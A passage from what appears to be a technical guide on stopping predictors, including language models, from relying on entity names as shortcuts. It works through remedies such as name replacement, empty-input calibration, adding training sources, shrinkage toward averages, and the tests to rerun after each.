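| None | 74.2% |
| Tell the model to ignore the names | 75.6% |
| Correct for the answer to an empty ticket | 78.1% |
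| Replace the names with letters | 89.3% |
| Ask with both sets of names and set aside disagreements | 89.2% on the remaining 81% of tickets |

Replacing names with letters worked best here, although it lowers accuracy where the names are informative. The instruction hardly helped, so callers can't assume a model will follow it. The last remedy is the two-call test described earlier, which suits callers who have to keep the names and can have a person check the remaining tickets.

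The correction is meant to remove a model's bias toward an option in the absence of evidence. The caller sends the request once with an empty ticket, divides each option's probability on later tickets by its probability on the empty one, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives "escalate" 60% for a real ticket and 75% for an empty one, with the remainder going to "hold". The ratios are 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for "escalate" and 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for "hold", so the corrected probability of "escalate" is 0.8/2.4 = 33%.

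Azizi and colleagues recommend this correction for models whose answers depend on names. It raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 78.9% to 86.3%, but lowered that of the standard version of Laya, which also depends on names, from 79.1% to 71.6%. It reduced the accuracy of VON, which ignores names, to 50%, the same as guessing. A caller should therefore test the correction on labelled cases before using it.

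### Adding more sources

Training on more entities and sources can help even if nobody knows which identifier the predictor uses. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell whether a text was used to fine-tune a language model. For each token, the classifier receives measurements of how the fine-tuned model's predictions differ from the original model's. These measurements contain no names, but they can still reflect quirks of a particular model or dataset.

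The researchers compared two training sets of 18,000 examples each. One came from a single combination of model and dataset, and the other had 600 examples from each of 30 combinations. The classifier trained on one combination had an AUC of 0.998 on new texts from that combination and 0.796 on texts from other combinations, a gap of 20.2 points. Training on 30 combinations reduced the gap to 0.2 points.

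However, most of the gap closed because the classifier did worse on familiar combinations. Its AUC on new combinations rose by 6.4 points to 0.860, while its AUC on familiar ones fell by nearly 14 points to about 0.86. Judging by the gap alone would overstate the improvement on new combinations about threefold. The lower score on familiar combinations may partly reflect having only 600 examples from each. With all 540,000 examples from the same 30 combinations, the AUC was above 0.91 on both familiar and new ones.

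The experiment changed the number of models and datasets together, so it doesn't show which matters more. Extra sources help only if they break the connection between the shortcut and the answer. Adding ten more hospitals that all use one scanner for cancer patients and another for healthy people would not stop a predictor from using the scanner to identify cancer patients.

### Shrinking entity effects towards the average

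If the same entities will recur, the developer may want to keep what the data show about each of them. *Shrinkage* limits how far a few records can move a prediction away from the average:

prediction = overall average + weight × (entity's average − overall average)

weight = number of records / (number of records + k)

The constant k is the variance within entities divided by the variance between them. In the worked example, these variances are 0.4 and 0.6 for a predictor that uses only the name, so k is 0.67. Suppose the average blood pressure across patients is 120 and one patient's records average 140. The table shows the prediction for that patient and the explained variance for patients with the same number of records.

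| Records | Weight | Prediction | Explained variance without shrinkage | With shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | No average available | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 132 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 136 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 139 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A new patient has no records, so the weight on the patient's own average is zero and the prediction is the overall average. Shrinkage helps most when a patient has few records, because a single reading is a poor guide to the patient's usual level. If the predictor also uses the content, the developer subtracts the effect of the content before calculating the averages. A new patient then gets the prediction based on the content.

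The person building the predictor can also shrink its estimates towards a group's average. If AI models score 50% on average and one developer's models average 62%, the estimate for a new model from that developer starts near 62%. This is often a better guess than 50%, but it relies on the developer's name. The estimate for a new developer's first model would start at 50%.

Shrinkage does little to reduce reliance on the names of well-known entities. For an entity with nine records, the entity's own average still has a weight of 0.93. If a record has the wrong name, the prediction will be almost as wrong as it would be without shrinkage. Shrinkage is therefore suitable when the names are reliable and the main problem is that some entities have few or no records.

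### Which tests to rerun

A change in overall accuracy doesn't show whether a remedy worked. Each remedy can fail in its own way, so the developer should choose a test that can detect that failure.

| Remedy | Test to rerun | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Try to recover the entity or source from the remaining fields | A hidden identifier remains |
| Replacement with properties | Count the entities behind each combination of properties | The properties together act as an ID |
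| Random hiding | Swap the names while they are visible | The predictor still follows any name it can see |
| Contradictory names | Swap new names in a new arrangement | The predictor learned to ignore only the names used in training |
| More sources | Test on a source that contributed no data | The sources share the same shortcut |
| Shrinkage | Score entities with zero, few and many records separately | A good average hides poor results for new entities |

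After any of these changes, the developer should repeat the entity-held-out split and compare the old and new predictors on the same records. Reporting results for known and new entities separately shows any loss in performance on the known ones and any gain on the new ones. For a pretrained language model, the new entities must also be absent from the pretraining data.

If the developer tries several remedies and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out entities, that score will tend to be too high. The final test therefore needs entities that were not used to choose the remedy.
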